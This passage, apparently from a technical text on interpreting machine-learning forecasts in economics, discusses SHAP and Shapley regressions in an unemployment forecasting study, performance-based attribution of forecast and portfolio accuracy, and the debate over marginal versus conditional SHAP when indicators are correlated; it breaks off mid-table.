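Most of the advantage comes from the financial crisis and its aftermath. The months from September 2008 onward account for about 70% of gradient boosting's gain over the autoregression, which uses only past unemployment, and almost 80% of its gain over ridge regression. In the 1990s, boosting beat the autoregression by only 0.012 points. All three models underpredicted the rise in unemployment during the crisis and overpredicted unemployment during the recovery, but boosting predicted the rise earlier and had the smallest bias.

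A single deep recession is weak evidence. Buckmann and Joseph compared the models with a Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether the gap between two models' errors is larger than chance would produce. Boosting's advantage over ridge regression is highly significant on this test, while its advantage over the autoregression has a p-value of 0.063. But they ran the test as if the forecasts were for one month ahead. Twelve-month forecasts from successive months have eleven months in common, so a single shock produces a long run of similar errors, and the 359 forecasts contain much less information than 359 independent ones would. A footnote gives one result with the test set to the twelve-month horizon, and it shows no significant difference in root mean squared error between the random forest and the autoregression. The evidence that machine learning beats the simplest benchmark is therefore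 weaker than it looks in the table.

The advantage also depends on the horizon. At one, three and six months the autoregression does about as well as the machine-learning models. At three years the autoregression's error is 0.80, compared with 0.61 for the random forest.

Data revisions made little difference to accuracy. For forecasts from August 2000 onwards, Buckmann and Joseph repeated the comparison using the data vintages available at the time, filling some gaps with revised series. Boosting's error was 0.63, compared with 0.62 on revised data, and the difference disappeared when they ignored the one-month publication delay. They explained only the forecasts from revised data.

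### Step 2: which indicators moved the forecasts?

Buckmann and Joseph computed SHAP values for every forecast, using 25 cluster centres that summarise the training months as the background. To rank the indicators, they used the *Shapley share*, the average fraction of each month's contributions that belongs to indicator $j$:

$$\bar\psi_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{|\phi_j(x_t)|}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}|\phi_k(x_t)|}.$$

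The shares of all indicators add up to one. Each contribution is divided by the total for its month before the months are averaged, so a quiet month counts as much as a crisis. If an indicator contributes 0.1 of a total of 0.2 points in a quiet month and 0.9 of a total of 1.0 in a crisis month, its Shapley share is 70%, the average of 50% and 90%, although it accounts for 83% of the movement over the two months.

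In the boosting model, four inputs account for about three quarters of the total: industrial production (22%), share prices (19%), consumption (18%) and lagged unemployment (18%). The other machine-learning models give a similar ranking, though they rely less on lagged unemployment. Ridge regression differs more, with share prices at 32%, personal income at 14% and lagged unemployment at only 3%.

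Permutation importance ranks the indicators differently from SHAP. In the random forest, for example, the three-month Treasury bill rate matters more by permutation than by Shapley share. Buckmann and Joseph attribute this to relations that changed after training, which affect permutation importance but not SHAP values. Two further calculations support this explanation. When they shuffled each indicator but measured the change in the forecast instead of the error, the ranking moved closer to SHAP's. When they measured the change in error but trained the models on months from the whole period, so that training and test data came from the same years, the two rankings aligned strongly.

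#### The learned curves

The study plots an indicator's SHAP value in each month against the indicator's own value and draws a smooth curve through the points to show the direction and shape of the effect. These charts use models trained on random draws from the whole period, each forecasting only the months left out of its draw. The training data therefore include months later than those being forecast, as well as neighbouring months that overlap with them. Boosting's error falls to 0.431 under these conditions, and the curves describe what the models can learn from sixty years of data rather than what a forecaster could have known in 1995.

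Ridge regression can only fit a straight line between share prices and the unemployment forecast, with higher prices lowering the forecast. The machine-learning models learned an asymmetric curve. A sharp fall in share prices raises their unemployment forecast a lot, but a strong rise lowers it only a little, and beyond some point further gains hardly change it.

The curve for lagged unemployment is an inverted U. After a moderate rise in unemployment the models forecast a further rise, while after a very large one their forecasts are lower. Many of the months on the downward slope fall in recessions. To examine this, Buckmann and Joseph added an input that marks recessions and measured its joint effect with lagged unemployment separately from the effect of each alone. During recessions, large past increases in unemployment pulled the forecast down further. But the new input barely reduced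 the error, from 0.559 to 0.554. They conclude that the model had already learned to treat recessions differently without an input that marked them.

All four machine-learning models learned very similar curves for the five most important inputs, even though they work differently and do not rank the inputs identically. Buckmann and Joseph take this agreement as a sign that the curves are meaningful. It makes it unlikely that the curves are an artifact of one algorithm, but they could still reflect chance patterns in the data, since all four models learned from the same few recessions.

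#### Drift and random seeds

Buckmann and Joseph also compared the curves for lagged unemployment from models trained up to three dates: the end of the 1990s, August 2008 and November 2019. Ridge regression found almost no relation between past and future changes in unemployment in the first two periods, but a clearly positive one after the crisis. The change came from a single episode, from May 2008 to March 2010, when unemployment was at least one percentage point higher every month than a year earlier. Boosting learned an inverted U in all three periods, but it was taller after the crisis, so the same rise in unemployment moved the forecast by more. This comparison covers only one indicator, and we return to whether other explanations are as steady in a later section.

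The random seed affected single forecasts more than rankings. Across ten seeds, the highest and lowest forecasts for the same month differed on average by 0.05 points for ridge regression, 0.14 for the random forest and 0.27 for the neural network, almost half that network's typical error. In the boosting model, the Shapley shares and the curves changed little from seed to seed, but the SHAP values for individual months sometimes changed substantially. Joseph and Buckmann (2023), in conference slides under the same title, report that the instability occurs when an indicator takes extreme values. Those are often the months policymakers most want explained. Buckmann and Joseph's remedy is to average over many trained models.

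### Step 3: did the contributions match the outcomes?

SHAP values take no account of outcomes, so the third step compares the two. It uses the *Shapley regression*, which Joseph (2019), in *Shapley regressions*, proposed as a counterpart to the significance tests that economists run on linear models. The analyst regresses the actual outcome on the SHAP values of the forecast:

$$y_t=\phi_0+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\beta_k\,\phi_k(x_t)+\varepsilon_t.$$

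Here $y_t$ is the outcome that the model forecast from $x_t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the remaining error. If $\beta_k$ is close to one, then in months when indicator $k$ added 0.3 points to the forecast, unemployment was about 0.3 points higher, other contributions being equal. A coefficient well above one means that the model moved its forecast in the right direction but too little. A coefficient between zero and one means that it moved the forecast too much, and a coefficient near zero means that the contributions were noise. The null hypothesis is $\beta_k\le 0$. The test is one-sided because a SHAP value already includes the direction of the effect, so a useful indicator must have a positive coefficient.

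In the inflation model from the previous section, a regression of inflation on the SHAP values gives coefficients of one for both the labour market and oil, apart from noise, if inflation follows the model. In the earlier case where inflation stopped responding to oil shocks and the forecaster kept the old model, regressing the new outcomes on the old SHAP values gives 0.97 for the labour market and −0.06 for oil. The coefficient near zero shows that oil's contribution no longer helps predict inflation.

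Joseph also needed a number that could stand in a results table where economists expect a coefficient. The regression's $\beta_k$ does not serve, because it measures how well the contributions fit the outcome and not how large they are. His *Shapley share coefficient* combines the Shapley share with a sign, taken from an ordinary linear regression of the target on the indicators, and with stars for the significance of $\beta_k$. Buckmann and Joseph report these results for 1990–2019:

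| Indicator | Boosting: share coefficient | Boosting: $\beta$ | Ridge: share coefficient | Ridge: $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −0.217*** | 1.13 | −0.185*** | 2.28 |
| S&P 500 | −0.191*** | 0.94 | −0.317*** | 0.91 |
| Consumption | −0.177*** | 1.10 | −0.173** | 0.97 |
| Lagged unemployment | +0.175*** | 1.44 | +0.031*** | 9.79 |
| Business loans | −0.066*** | 3.09 | −0.035*** | 5.62 |
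| Treasury bill rate | −0.062*** | 4.27 | −0.042 | −6.82 |
| Personal income | +0.040 | −0.39 | +0.138 | −0.66 |
| Oil price | −0.035 | 0.30 | −0.055 | −2.26 |
| Consumer prices | +0.021 | 0.27 | +0.014 | −4.29 |
| Money supply | −0.016 | −8.47 | −0.009 | −18.55 |

*Three stars mark significance at the 1% level and two at the 5% level.*

Boosting used its top three indicators almost exactly as strongly as the outcomes warranted. It responded to business loans and the Treasury bill rate in the right direction but three to four times too weakly. The last four indicators added nothing reliable. Ridge regression has a more serious fault, because personal income supplied 14% of its contributions but had no detectable connection with the outcome. For the money supply, the one-sided p-value in the boosting model is 1.000, so the coefficient lies far below zero and the contributions, though tiny,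 tended to point the wrong way.

The plus sign on lagged unemployment can mislead, because the learned curve first rises and then falls. The coefficient of −0.217 on industrial production means that production made up 21.7% of the contributions. It does not give the change in unemployment that would follow from a one-point fall in production. Buckmann and Joseph acknowledge that a single statistic cannot fully describe a nonlinear model.

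#### When the test is valid

The inputs to a Shapley regression are themselves estimates, which econometricians call *generated regressors*. An ordinary regression doesn't account for the error in these estimates, so it can overstate the precision of its results. Joseph addresses this by training the model on one sample and running the regression on another, which a walk-forward test already does.

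The model must also learn fast enough. Let $n$ be the number of training observations and suppose the model's avoidable error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\xi}$. The test sample should then contain at most $n^{2\xi}$ observations. If four times as much data halves the avoidable error, $\xi$ is 1/2 and the test sample may be as long as the training sample. Many machine-learning models learn more slowly. Joseph and Buckmann suggest 1/4 as a cautious value, which would allow only 20 test months for 400 training months, compared with the 359 in the unemployment study. The limit affects any claim that a coefficient equals one, but Joseph shows that it does not affect the test against zero, so it does not undermine the stars in the table.

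In a later version of the paper, *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, Joseph avoids the limit by rotating the training and test samples, so that each observation is in a test sample once, and taking the median result. That version assumes that observations are independent, but monthly economic data are not, and rotation would let a forecasting model train on data from after the period it forecasts. The regression can at least use standard errors that allow for correlation over time, which overlapping twelve-month forecasts require.

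Finally, the result holds only for the range of conditions in the test sample, because a nonlinear model may fit well under some conditions and badly under others. The coefficients above apply to the conditions of 1990 to 2019 and not to an event like the pandemic.

In theory, each coefficient's true value is one if the indicator carries a signal and zero if it does not. With enough data the estimates should approach these values, so Joseph treats them as a measure of how much the model has learned. On this reading, the 4.27 for the Treasury bill rate means that the model has detected a signal but has not yet learned its full size. In a forecasting test, it could also mean that interest rates came to matter more after the training period, and the regression cannot distinguish between these explanations.

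### Who gets to see what

Buckmann and Joseph label nearly all of their charts and tables with an intended audience. The three audiences are analysts, who build the model; managers, who filter information from several teams; and decision makers, together with the people they answer to. Charts and tables that suit decision makers also suit the other two groups.

| Result | Intended audience |
|---|---|
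| Errors by model and period; chart of forecasts and outcomes | Managers and decision makers |
| Shapley shares | Decision makers, for the best model only |
| Learned curves | Analysts, to compare models; decision makers, for one model if the curves are robust |
| Curves from different training periods | Analysts |
| Shapley regression | Analysts, to compare models; decision makers, for the boosting model only |
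| Effects of random seeds and data vintages | Analysts |

The researchers would show the regression table only to decision makers who already know how to read one. They include permutation importance for illustration and assign it no audience. These choices of audience are their own judgement, and they did not test them on a committee.

None of the charts breaks down the forecast for a single month, although Buckmann and Joseph write that such breakdowns will often be more useful in practice than a ranking. A policymaker would want the latest forecast's baseline and ten contributions, the learned curves that show whether today's values are unusual, and the regression results that show which contributions have deserved attention in the past. If the Treasury bill rate adds 0.1 points to the forecast, its coefficient of 4.27 suggests that the model's contributions from this variable have tended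 to be too small.

### Ten inputs or ninety-seven?

Using all 97 FRED-MD series without gaps for the period made some models more accurate but made the explanations much harder to use. The random forest's error fell from 0.58 to 0.55 and ridge regression's from 0.64 to 0.58, while boosting's rose from 0.56 to 0.58. The ten largest Shapley shares added up to only 41% in the forest and about a third in the neural network and support vector regression. Covering 80% would take between 39 and 53 indicators. The models also agreed less. The shares in the neural network and support vector regression had a correlation of 0.93, but the forest's had a correlation of only about 0.7 with either, and the learned curves no longer matched.

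Economists often condense many series into a few *principal components*, weighted averages that capture as much of the common movement as possible. With two or three components, the machine-learning models reached errors of 0.52 or 0.53, lower than with the ten chosen inputs. But each component mixes nearly all the series. The first gives more weight to jobs and output and the second to interest and exchange rates, and neither has a simple economic meaning. Buckmann and Joseph therefore prefer a small set of indicators chosen by experts. They add that people tend to want explanations with few causes and that the Shapley regression loses statistical power as the number of indicators grows.

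Goulet Coulombe (2022) raised this issue in *A Meditation on An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow*, a discussion given at the Bank of England. Ridge regression on three components has an error of 0.54, slightly below the 0.56 of boosting on ten inputs. Accuracy therefore does not settle whether a forecaster should use a linear model of three barely intelligible components or a nonlinear model of indicators picked "semi-arbitrarily", and the explanation given to the policymaker depends on which one the analyst picks. Goulet Coulombe still finds the ten indicators more promising, but doubts that nonlinearity is the main obstacle to interpretation in macroeconomics. He thinks the larger problem is that forecasters have more than a hundred closely correlated series and far fewer underlying economic shocks.

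The objection is valid but limited. The SHAP values explain one adequate model among several, and only the ten indicators chosen as inputs can receive any credit. Buckmann and Joseph say their selection is probably not the best possible subset.

### Later uses

The study appeared in the International Journal of Central Banking in October 2023 (Buckmann and Joseph, 2023), with its main conclusions unchanged. Economists have since used parts of the workflow elsewhere. In *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India*, Pratap, Pawar and Sengupta (2025) ran a Shapley regression on a random forest for Indian inflation and identified expected inflation, past inflation, rainfall and the output gap as the main drivers. They had 93 quarters of data, far less than the unemployment study had. At the Czech National Bank, Blaha (2026) added a Shapley decomposition to inflation forecasts from a type of random forest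 that predicts a range of outcomes.

Buckmann has since become more cautious. In *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods*, Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025) argue that Shapley values don't make a black-box model interpretable on their own, because a complex model inevitably produces complex explanations. A lender may need to explain one refused loan, they write, but a central bank wants to understand inflation in general and would have to study many SHAP values and interactions to do so. They recommend building economic structure into the model before training. *Blockwise Boosted Inflation* (Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger, 2025) does this for UK inflation with boosted trees that must respond to supply and demand indicators in the direction that economic theory predicts.

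## Which indicators made the forecasts accurate?

SHAP ranks indicators by how far they moved the forecasts. A forecaster deciding which data to pay for needs them ranked by how much they reduced the errors. The Shapley regression in the unemployment study tests whether contributions matched the outcomes, but it does not divide the model's accuracy among the indicators. Shapley's rule can do that if it is applied to the forecast error instead of the forecast.

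### How an influential indicator can make forecasts worse

Suppose a model forecasts inflation, in per cent, by adding a contribution from wages and a contribution from the oil price to a baseline of 2.0. Over four quarters it does the following:

| Quarter | SHAP value: wages | SHAP value: oil | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Effect on error: wages | Effect on error: oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
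| 1 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.50 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 3 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.75 | +1.50 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Average | 0.5 (absolute) | 1.0 (absolute) | | | 0.75 | **−0.25** | **+0.25** |

The last two columns show each indicator's share, under Shapley's rule, of the difference between the model's squared error and that of a constant forecast of 2.0. In the third quarter, the constant forecast misses by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. If oil is added first, the forecast rises to 3.0 and the squared error to 2.25, an increase of 2. If wages are added first, the forecast is 1.5, which is exactly right, and adding oil then raises the squared error from 0 to 1. Oil's value is the average of the two increases, 1.5.

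Oil ranks first by SHAP because it moved the forecasts twice as much as wages did. But it also raised the average squared error by 0.25, which cancelled the benefit of the wage data, so the model did no better than a constant forecast of 2.0. The model's average squared error was 0.75, and it would have been 0.25 with wages alone.

Wages get a positive value in the second and fourth quarters, meaning that they made the forecast less accurate, although wages alone would have given a perfect forecast in both. Oil had pushed the forecast too far, and wages pushed it further in the same direction. The two contributions to the forecast add up, but squared errors do not, so an indicator's usefulness depends on the errors that the others introduce.

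### Dividing the out-of-sample error

Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022), in *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, turned this calculation into a general method, the *performance-based Shapley value* (PBSV). Let $v_t(S)$ be the expected forecast for date $t$ when the analyst knows only the indicators in $S$, as before. For squared errors, the payoff of the group is its average loss over the test period,

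$$\ell(S)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(y_t-v_t(S)\bigr)^2,$$

and the Shapley formula, with $\ell$ in place of $v_t$, gives the value of each indicator. A negative value means that the indicator made the forecasts more accurate. The values of all the indicators, plus the loss of the forecasts that use none of them, add up exactly to the model's loss. The method works with any model and any loss function.

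A walk-forward test produces a new model at each retraining, so there is no single model to explain. The PBSV uses each forecast from the model that made it and fills in the indicators treated as unknown from that model's training sample. To estimate the values from random orders of the indicators, the analyst applies each order to every date and computes the loss over the whole period each time an indicator is added. Computing the partial forecasts is slow, but once they are stored, dividing up a different loss function or the loss over a shorter period takes no noticeable time.

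The PBSV can show that an indicator made forecasts worse even when permutation importance does not. In the earlier example, where inflation stopped responding to oil shocks but the forecaster kept the old model, oil's permutation importance was zero, but its PBSV was +0.28 squared percentage points. The PBSV is positive because it compares the model's forecast with one that averages over the possible values of oil, which is better than one that reacts to oil shocks.

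A short test period can make a good indicator look harmful. The documentation of the researchers' software on PyPI, a public library of Python packages, simulates 500 days in which three inputs always matter equally. Over the 400 test days, a linear regression has a root mean squared error of 0.93. Without any inputs the error would be 2.11, and the three inputs reduce it by 0.41, 0.39 and 0.37. But in the first ten days alone, the third input raises the error by 0.32. The relation had not changed, and ten random errors were enough to reverse the sign. The same can happen when economists divide up the forecast errors of a dozen quarters since the pandemic.

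#### What US inflation forecasts revealed

Borup and colleagues found that the indicators that mattered most for their models' predictions of US inflation in the training data were not always the ones that made the forecasts more accurate. They used simulations to examine three possible causes. A model may *overfit*, relying on an indicator because of a pattern that arose by chance. The relation between an indicator and inflation may break down after training. Or an indicator's volatility may change. If it varied widely in the training years but little afterwards, it will have large SHAP values in the training sample but will hardly change later forecasts, so it can neither improve nor worsen them much. Buckmann and Joseph also cite a breakdown in the relation between indicator and outcome to explain why SHAP and permutation importance rank indicators differently in their unemployment model.

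The 2024 revision of the paper adds a *model accordance score*, which measures how closely two rankings of the indicators agree. One ranks them by the size of their contributions to the training-sample predictions, across all the models in the sequence, and the other by their PBSV. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical. In the four-quarter example they are opposite, because oil ranks first on influence and wages rank first on accuracy. A model with small errors but a low score has forecast well for reasons that differ from what it learned in training, so a forecaster has less cause to expect it to keep forecasting well. But the score compares only ranks, so a model can score 1 even if its least influential indicators make its forecasts worse.

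### Dividing a portfolio's performance

Investors care about forecast errors only as far as they affect returns. A model can misjudge every share's return badly and still make money if it ranks the shares correctly. Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues (2025) therefore use a measure of investment performance as the payoff in *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance*. For each group of known indicators, they compute the model's forecasts, build the portfolio an investor would have chosen from them, and measure its performance over the whole test period. They then use Shapley's rule to divide the result among the indicators.

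They tested the method on US shares from 1973 to 2021. Each month a gradient boosting model, retrained on a rolling window, used 207 characteristics of each company to predict which fifth of the market its share would be in the next month. The portfolio held the shares in the predicted top fifth and short positions in those in the bottom fifth, leaving out the smallest companies. Its annual *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns, was 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the whole market. These figures exclude trading costs.

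To keep the computation manageable, the researchers sorted the 207 characteristics into 20 groups and treated each group as one player. These are the contributions to the Sharpe ratio:

| Group | 1973–2021 | 1973–2002 | 2003–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market portfolio (baseline) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Risk (such as volatility and sensitivity to the market) | +0.35 | +0.60 | +0.04 |
| Earnings (such as surprises in reported profits) | +0.20 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
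| Seasonal momentum (such as returns in the same month of past years) | +0.16 | +0.21 | +0.08 |
| Momentum (such as returns over the past year) | +0.15 | +0.27 | −0.08 |
| Investment (such as growth in assets) | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Ownership (such as holdings by institutions) | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| Other 14 groups | +0.43 | +0.67 | +0.05 |
| **Total** | **1.80** | **2.38** | **0.95** |

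The top four groups account for 65% of the improvement over the market. Most of the improvement came before 2003. In the later period, the model added only 0.18 to the market's Sharpe ratio, and 11 of the 20 groups had negative contributions. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that investors may have learned of these patterns from academic studies and traded on them until they faded, which would explain part of the decline. The later figures are also imprecise. Even if monthly returns are independent, a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 measured over 19 years has a standard error of about 0.23, and the study gives no margins of error for the contributions.

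A group's usefulness also depends on the performance measure. Momentum added 4.5 percentage points to the average annual return, nearly as much as the risk group, but raised volatility by 2.3 points, so it ranks only fourth by Sharpe ratio. Trading volume lowered the return by 0.7 points and volatility by 1.2, and slightly raised the Sharpe ratio.

The researchers also chose to assume that an investor with no indicators would hold the market portfolio. The first group of indicators added therefore gets credit both for its information and for the investor's switch from holding the market to buying some shares and selling others short. Each group is added first in a twentieth of all orders, which limits the effect on any one value, but a different starting portfolio would change the values.

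#### A cheaper method with different answers

A simpler method is to set one group's characteristics at a time to the middle of their range and record how much performance falls. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared the two methods on the portfolio's *alpha*, the part of its return that exposure to six common risk factors cannot explain. The Shapley contributions add up to the actual alpha of 19.45% a year, while the simpler method's add up to 27.68%. The simpler method gives the risk group 7.94 points instead of 4.34, and the contributions of five of the 20 groups change sign. Shuffling the groups' values instead of setting them to the middle of their range gave similar results.

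The simpler method always removes a group from the full set, so it counts the whole of any interaction toward every group involved. Cai, Li and Wang (2025), in *Electricity Market Predictability*, raise the same objection to judging an input's importance in their Singapore electricity-price models by how much the fit drops without it. They propose splitting each group's effect into a part of its own and a part it shares with other groups.

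Goulet Coulombe and colleagues conclude that the Shapley values are more accurate. That is true for dividing the total, but the simpler method gives investors the right answer about what this model would have earned with the risk group switched off and everything else left in place.

They also propose improving a portfolio in real time by leaving out any group whose contribution was negative over, say, the previous 60 months, but they have not tested this rule. Momentum helped for three decades and then did harm, so a rule that looks back five years would have reacted late.

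### Retraining the model without the data

Both of these methods *mask* indicators, meaning that they keep the trained models and average over the values of the indicators treated as unknown. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* instead trains a new model for every group of inputs. The study tests whether the individual prices behind the UK consumer price index help to forecast inflation one to 24 months ahead. For each of 11 spending categories, the researchers summarised the month's price changes in 11 statistics, such as the share of prices that did not change. With 12 monthly values of each statistic, there are 1,452 inputs, plus indicators for the calendar month.

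They trained gradient boosting on these inputs and combined its forecast with two others, one from past inflation alone and one from a large set of macroeconomic series. The weights in the combination shift towards whichever forecast has recently been more accurate. The payoff is the percentage by which the three-forecast combination reduces the mean absolute error of a combination without the price data. Five groups of inputs are the players:

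| Group of inputs | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prices that did not change | +0.09 | −0.12 |
| Centre of the distribution of price changes | −0.78 | +0.68 |
| Top of the distribution | −0.20 | +0.77 |
| Bottom of the distribution | +0.26 | +0.53 |
| Calendar months | +0.24 | +1.04 |
| **Total reduction in error (%)** | **−0.40** | **+2.91** |

*Positive values mean smaller errors. Averages over the 24 horizons.*

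The price data did not improve the forecasts while inflation was stable, and improved them modestly once it became volatile. That improvement came from the size of price changes, while how often firms change prices, a central quantity in economic theories of price setting, contributed almost nothing. After 2020, the effect of the price data varied widely around its average, from a 4% increase in error at the 17-month horizon to a reduction of almost 10% at 21 months.

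The calendar months made the largest contribution after 2020, although they contain no price data. The other two forecasts already allow for seasonal patterns, so the researchers attribute this contribution to the combination of seasonal timing with the price statistics. The design of the game may also account for some of this contribution. The empty group stands for a combination of two forecasts, so the first group to join also gets credit for adding a third. Averaging in even a mediocre forecast can reduce errors. Each of the five groups joins first in a fifth of all orders.

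Five players make 32 groups, and the researchers retrained the model for every group at every forecast date. Each smaller model reuses the learning rate and number of trees chosen for the full model at that date, from data available at the time, instead of repeating the search over 49 combinations. Reusing these settings keeps later information out of the test and limits the computation for the whole decomposition to about 1.3 times that of training the original model once. However, settings suited to more than 1,400 inputs may suit 11 calendar indicators badly, so small groups may look less useful than they could be.

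### Masking and retraining answer different questions

Retraining is practical with five players but quickly becomes impractical with more. In the unemployment study, the full set of ten inputs alone required about 9,000 trained models, because Buckmann and Joseph averaged over 300 models in each of 30 years. Repeating that for all 1,023 non-empty groups would take about 9 million. Masking needs no new training, but it can also take a lot of computation, because the models must produce forecasts for many artificial cases. The portfolio study used 100 random orders and a tenth of the training data as background, and still needed about 176 trillion model evaluations, which took 580 core-months, or about 48 years on one processor core. A check with a hundredth of the training data gave similar results with a tenth of the computation.

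Masking measures how much the trained model gained from an indicator. It suits a forecaster who wants to know why last year's forecasts went wrong, because it tests the model that made them. Retraining measures how well forecasters could have done with and without the data, which a statistical office needs to know before it stops collecting a series. An input that the trained model ignores has zero importance under masking, but it can have positive importance under retraining if a model trained without the other inputs would have used it.

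Suppose two series, A and B, contain the same information, so that using either one or both reduces the error by 1 point. If the trained model uses only A, masking credits A with the full point and B with nothing. Retraining the model for every group of series gives each half a point. Dropping one series at a time and retraining gives both zero, and a forecaster who discarded both because of those zeros would increase the error by 1 point.

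## What happens to the ranking when indicators move together?

When factories cut output they also cut jobs, so industrial production and employment tend to fall in the same months. Such strong correlation among indicators, called *collinearity*, can change an attribution even if the model stays the same. Series A and B in the last example were an extreme case because they contained identical information. Most economic series overlap only partly, and the credit each one gets depends on how the analyst fills in the indicators treated as unknown.

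### Two explanations of one forecast

Let $x_1$ be the growth of industrial production and $x_2$ the growth of employment. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The forecast is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so the model ignores employment. This month both indicators are 1, so the forecast is 1. The baseline is 0.

Marginal and conditional SHAP differ here only when the analyst knows employment but not production. Marginal SHAP then averages production over all months, which gives 0, while conditional SHAP averages it only over months when employment is 1, which gives 0.9.

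| Known indicators | Expected forecast, marginal | Expected forecast, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Production | 1 | 1 |
| Employment | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal SHAP gives production 1 and employment 0. The conditional values, averaged over the two orders of joining, are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.9)=0.55,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.9-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.45.$$

If the correlation were zero, conditional SHAP would also give 1 and 0, so the correlation alone moved almost half of the credit to an indicator the model does not use.

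The marginal values describe how the model uses its inputs. Correcting an error in this month's employment figure would not change the forecast, so employment's marginal value is zero. The conditional values also reflect how the indicators move together in the data. Suppose the employment figure comes out a week before the production figure. An economist who knows the model and sees employment at 1 should expect a forecast of 0.9, so the employment figure is informative even though the model never uses it.

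Conditional values look strangest in unusual months. If production is 1 and employment is −1, their conditional values are 1.45 and −0.45. A reader would conclude that weak employment had pulled the forecast down, but the forecast is still exactly 1.

### The dispute over the two versions

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but Kernel SHAP draws the unknown inputs independently of the known ones, which they justified as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that drawing the inputs independently was the right method and that attempts to improve it made it worse.

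The argument for marginal SHAP distinguishes a quantity in the economy from the number entered into the model. Production and employment are linked in the economy, but they are separate inputs to the model, and the forecast depends only on the numbers entered. To measure an input's effect, the analyst should therefore set that input and let the others vary as they usually do, which is how marginal SHAP works. This argument needs no assumptions about which economic variables cause which, unlike causal Shapley values, which *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) introduced.

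Credit for unused inputs also occurs in practice. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a linear model of diabetes that used only three of ten inputs, and conditional SHAP assigned credit to the other seven.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, defended the conditional version. They argued that the payoff of a group of inputs should be the best guess of the forecast given only those inputs, and that a good guess uses the correlations among the inputs. They warned that marginal values may be very wrong when inputs are strongly dependent, even for a linear model.

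Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, noted that marginal SHAP can explain two models differently even if they behave the same on all real data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for relying on the person's sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, but the marginal value of sex fell to zero. The conditional values of the two networks were similar. An economic forecaster could likewise remove a controversial indicator from a model and leave a close substitute in place. Marginal SHAP would then give the indicator no importance, although the model would still have most of the indicator's information.

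Frye and colleagues also compared conditional SHAP with retraining. They predicted whether people had used LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs, and trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those answers. They then used Shapley's rule to divide the forests' accuracy among the ten answers, and the result agreed with the conditional values from a single forest trained on all ten. Conditional SHAP can therefore show which inputs are informative without retraining, but the theory behind this holds only for a model close to the best possible one.

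*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice between marginal and conditional rankings depends on the purpose, and its two experiments support this. The first used a model of loan defaults and reset each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking included inputs that the model barely used. The second experiment simulated patients' response to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of those 40.

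Part of the second result, however, came from the model, a lasso regression, which tends to pick one input from a correlated set and drop the rest. An elastic net regression shares the weight among correlated inputs, so even marginal SHAP spreads the credit among them. A forecaster who wants similar series to share credit can therefore choose a model that shares weight among them and still explain that model faithfully.

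Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, rejected both marginal and conditional SHAP as general measures of importance. They object to marginal SHAP because it runs the model on combinations of values that do not occur, and to conditional SHAP because its results depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Suppose the analyst of the production model adds an exact copy of the employment series, and the model ignores both. The conditional value of production falls from 0.55 to 0.40, and the two employment series get 0.30 each. With nine identical employment series, production gets only 0.19. FRED-MD breaks employment down by industry into many similar series, so conditional SHAP could make production look minor even in a model that uses nothing else.

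Under strong collinearity, neither version of SHAP meets both of the conditions for faithfulness set out at the start. Conditional SHAP gives employment 0.45, although changing the employment input does not affect the forecast. Marginal SHAP correctly predicts the effect of such changes, but it does so by testing the model in situations it was not trained for. The marginal version is better for checking a model before a committee relies on it, because an analyst needs to know which inputs can move the forecast. The conditional version suits questions about the data, such as which early releases are most informative about a forecast that economists cannot yet compute.

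Researchers have also tried to combine the two approaches. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the credit into a part from the model and a part from the dependence between inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the marginal approach but restricts it to realistic combinations of inputs. A simpler option is to report both versions. In the example, they differ by 0.45, which is the credit that correlation moved from production to employment.

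### Shuffling creates months that never happened

Permutation importance has a similar problem. Suppose the outcome is now $y=x_1+x_2$ plus noise, the model has learned this equation exactly, and the correlation is still 0.9. Shuffling production replaces each $x_1$ with a value $x_1'$ from another month, so the squared error rises by $E[(x_1-x_1')^2]=2.0$, twice the variance of production.

If the forecaster instead drops production and refits the model, the new model is $1.9x_2$, because employment now stands in for production as well. The error rises by only $1-0.9^2=0.19$, the variance of the part of production that employment cannot predict.

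| Change | Rise in squared error, correlation 0 | Rise in squared error, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
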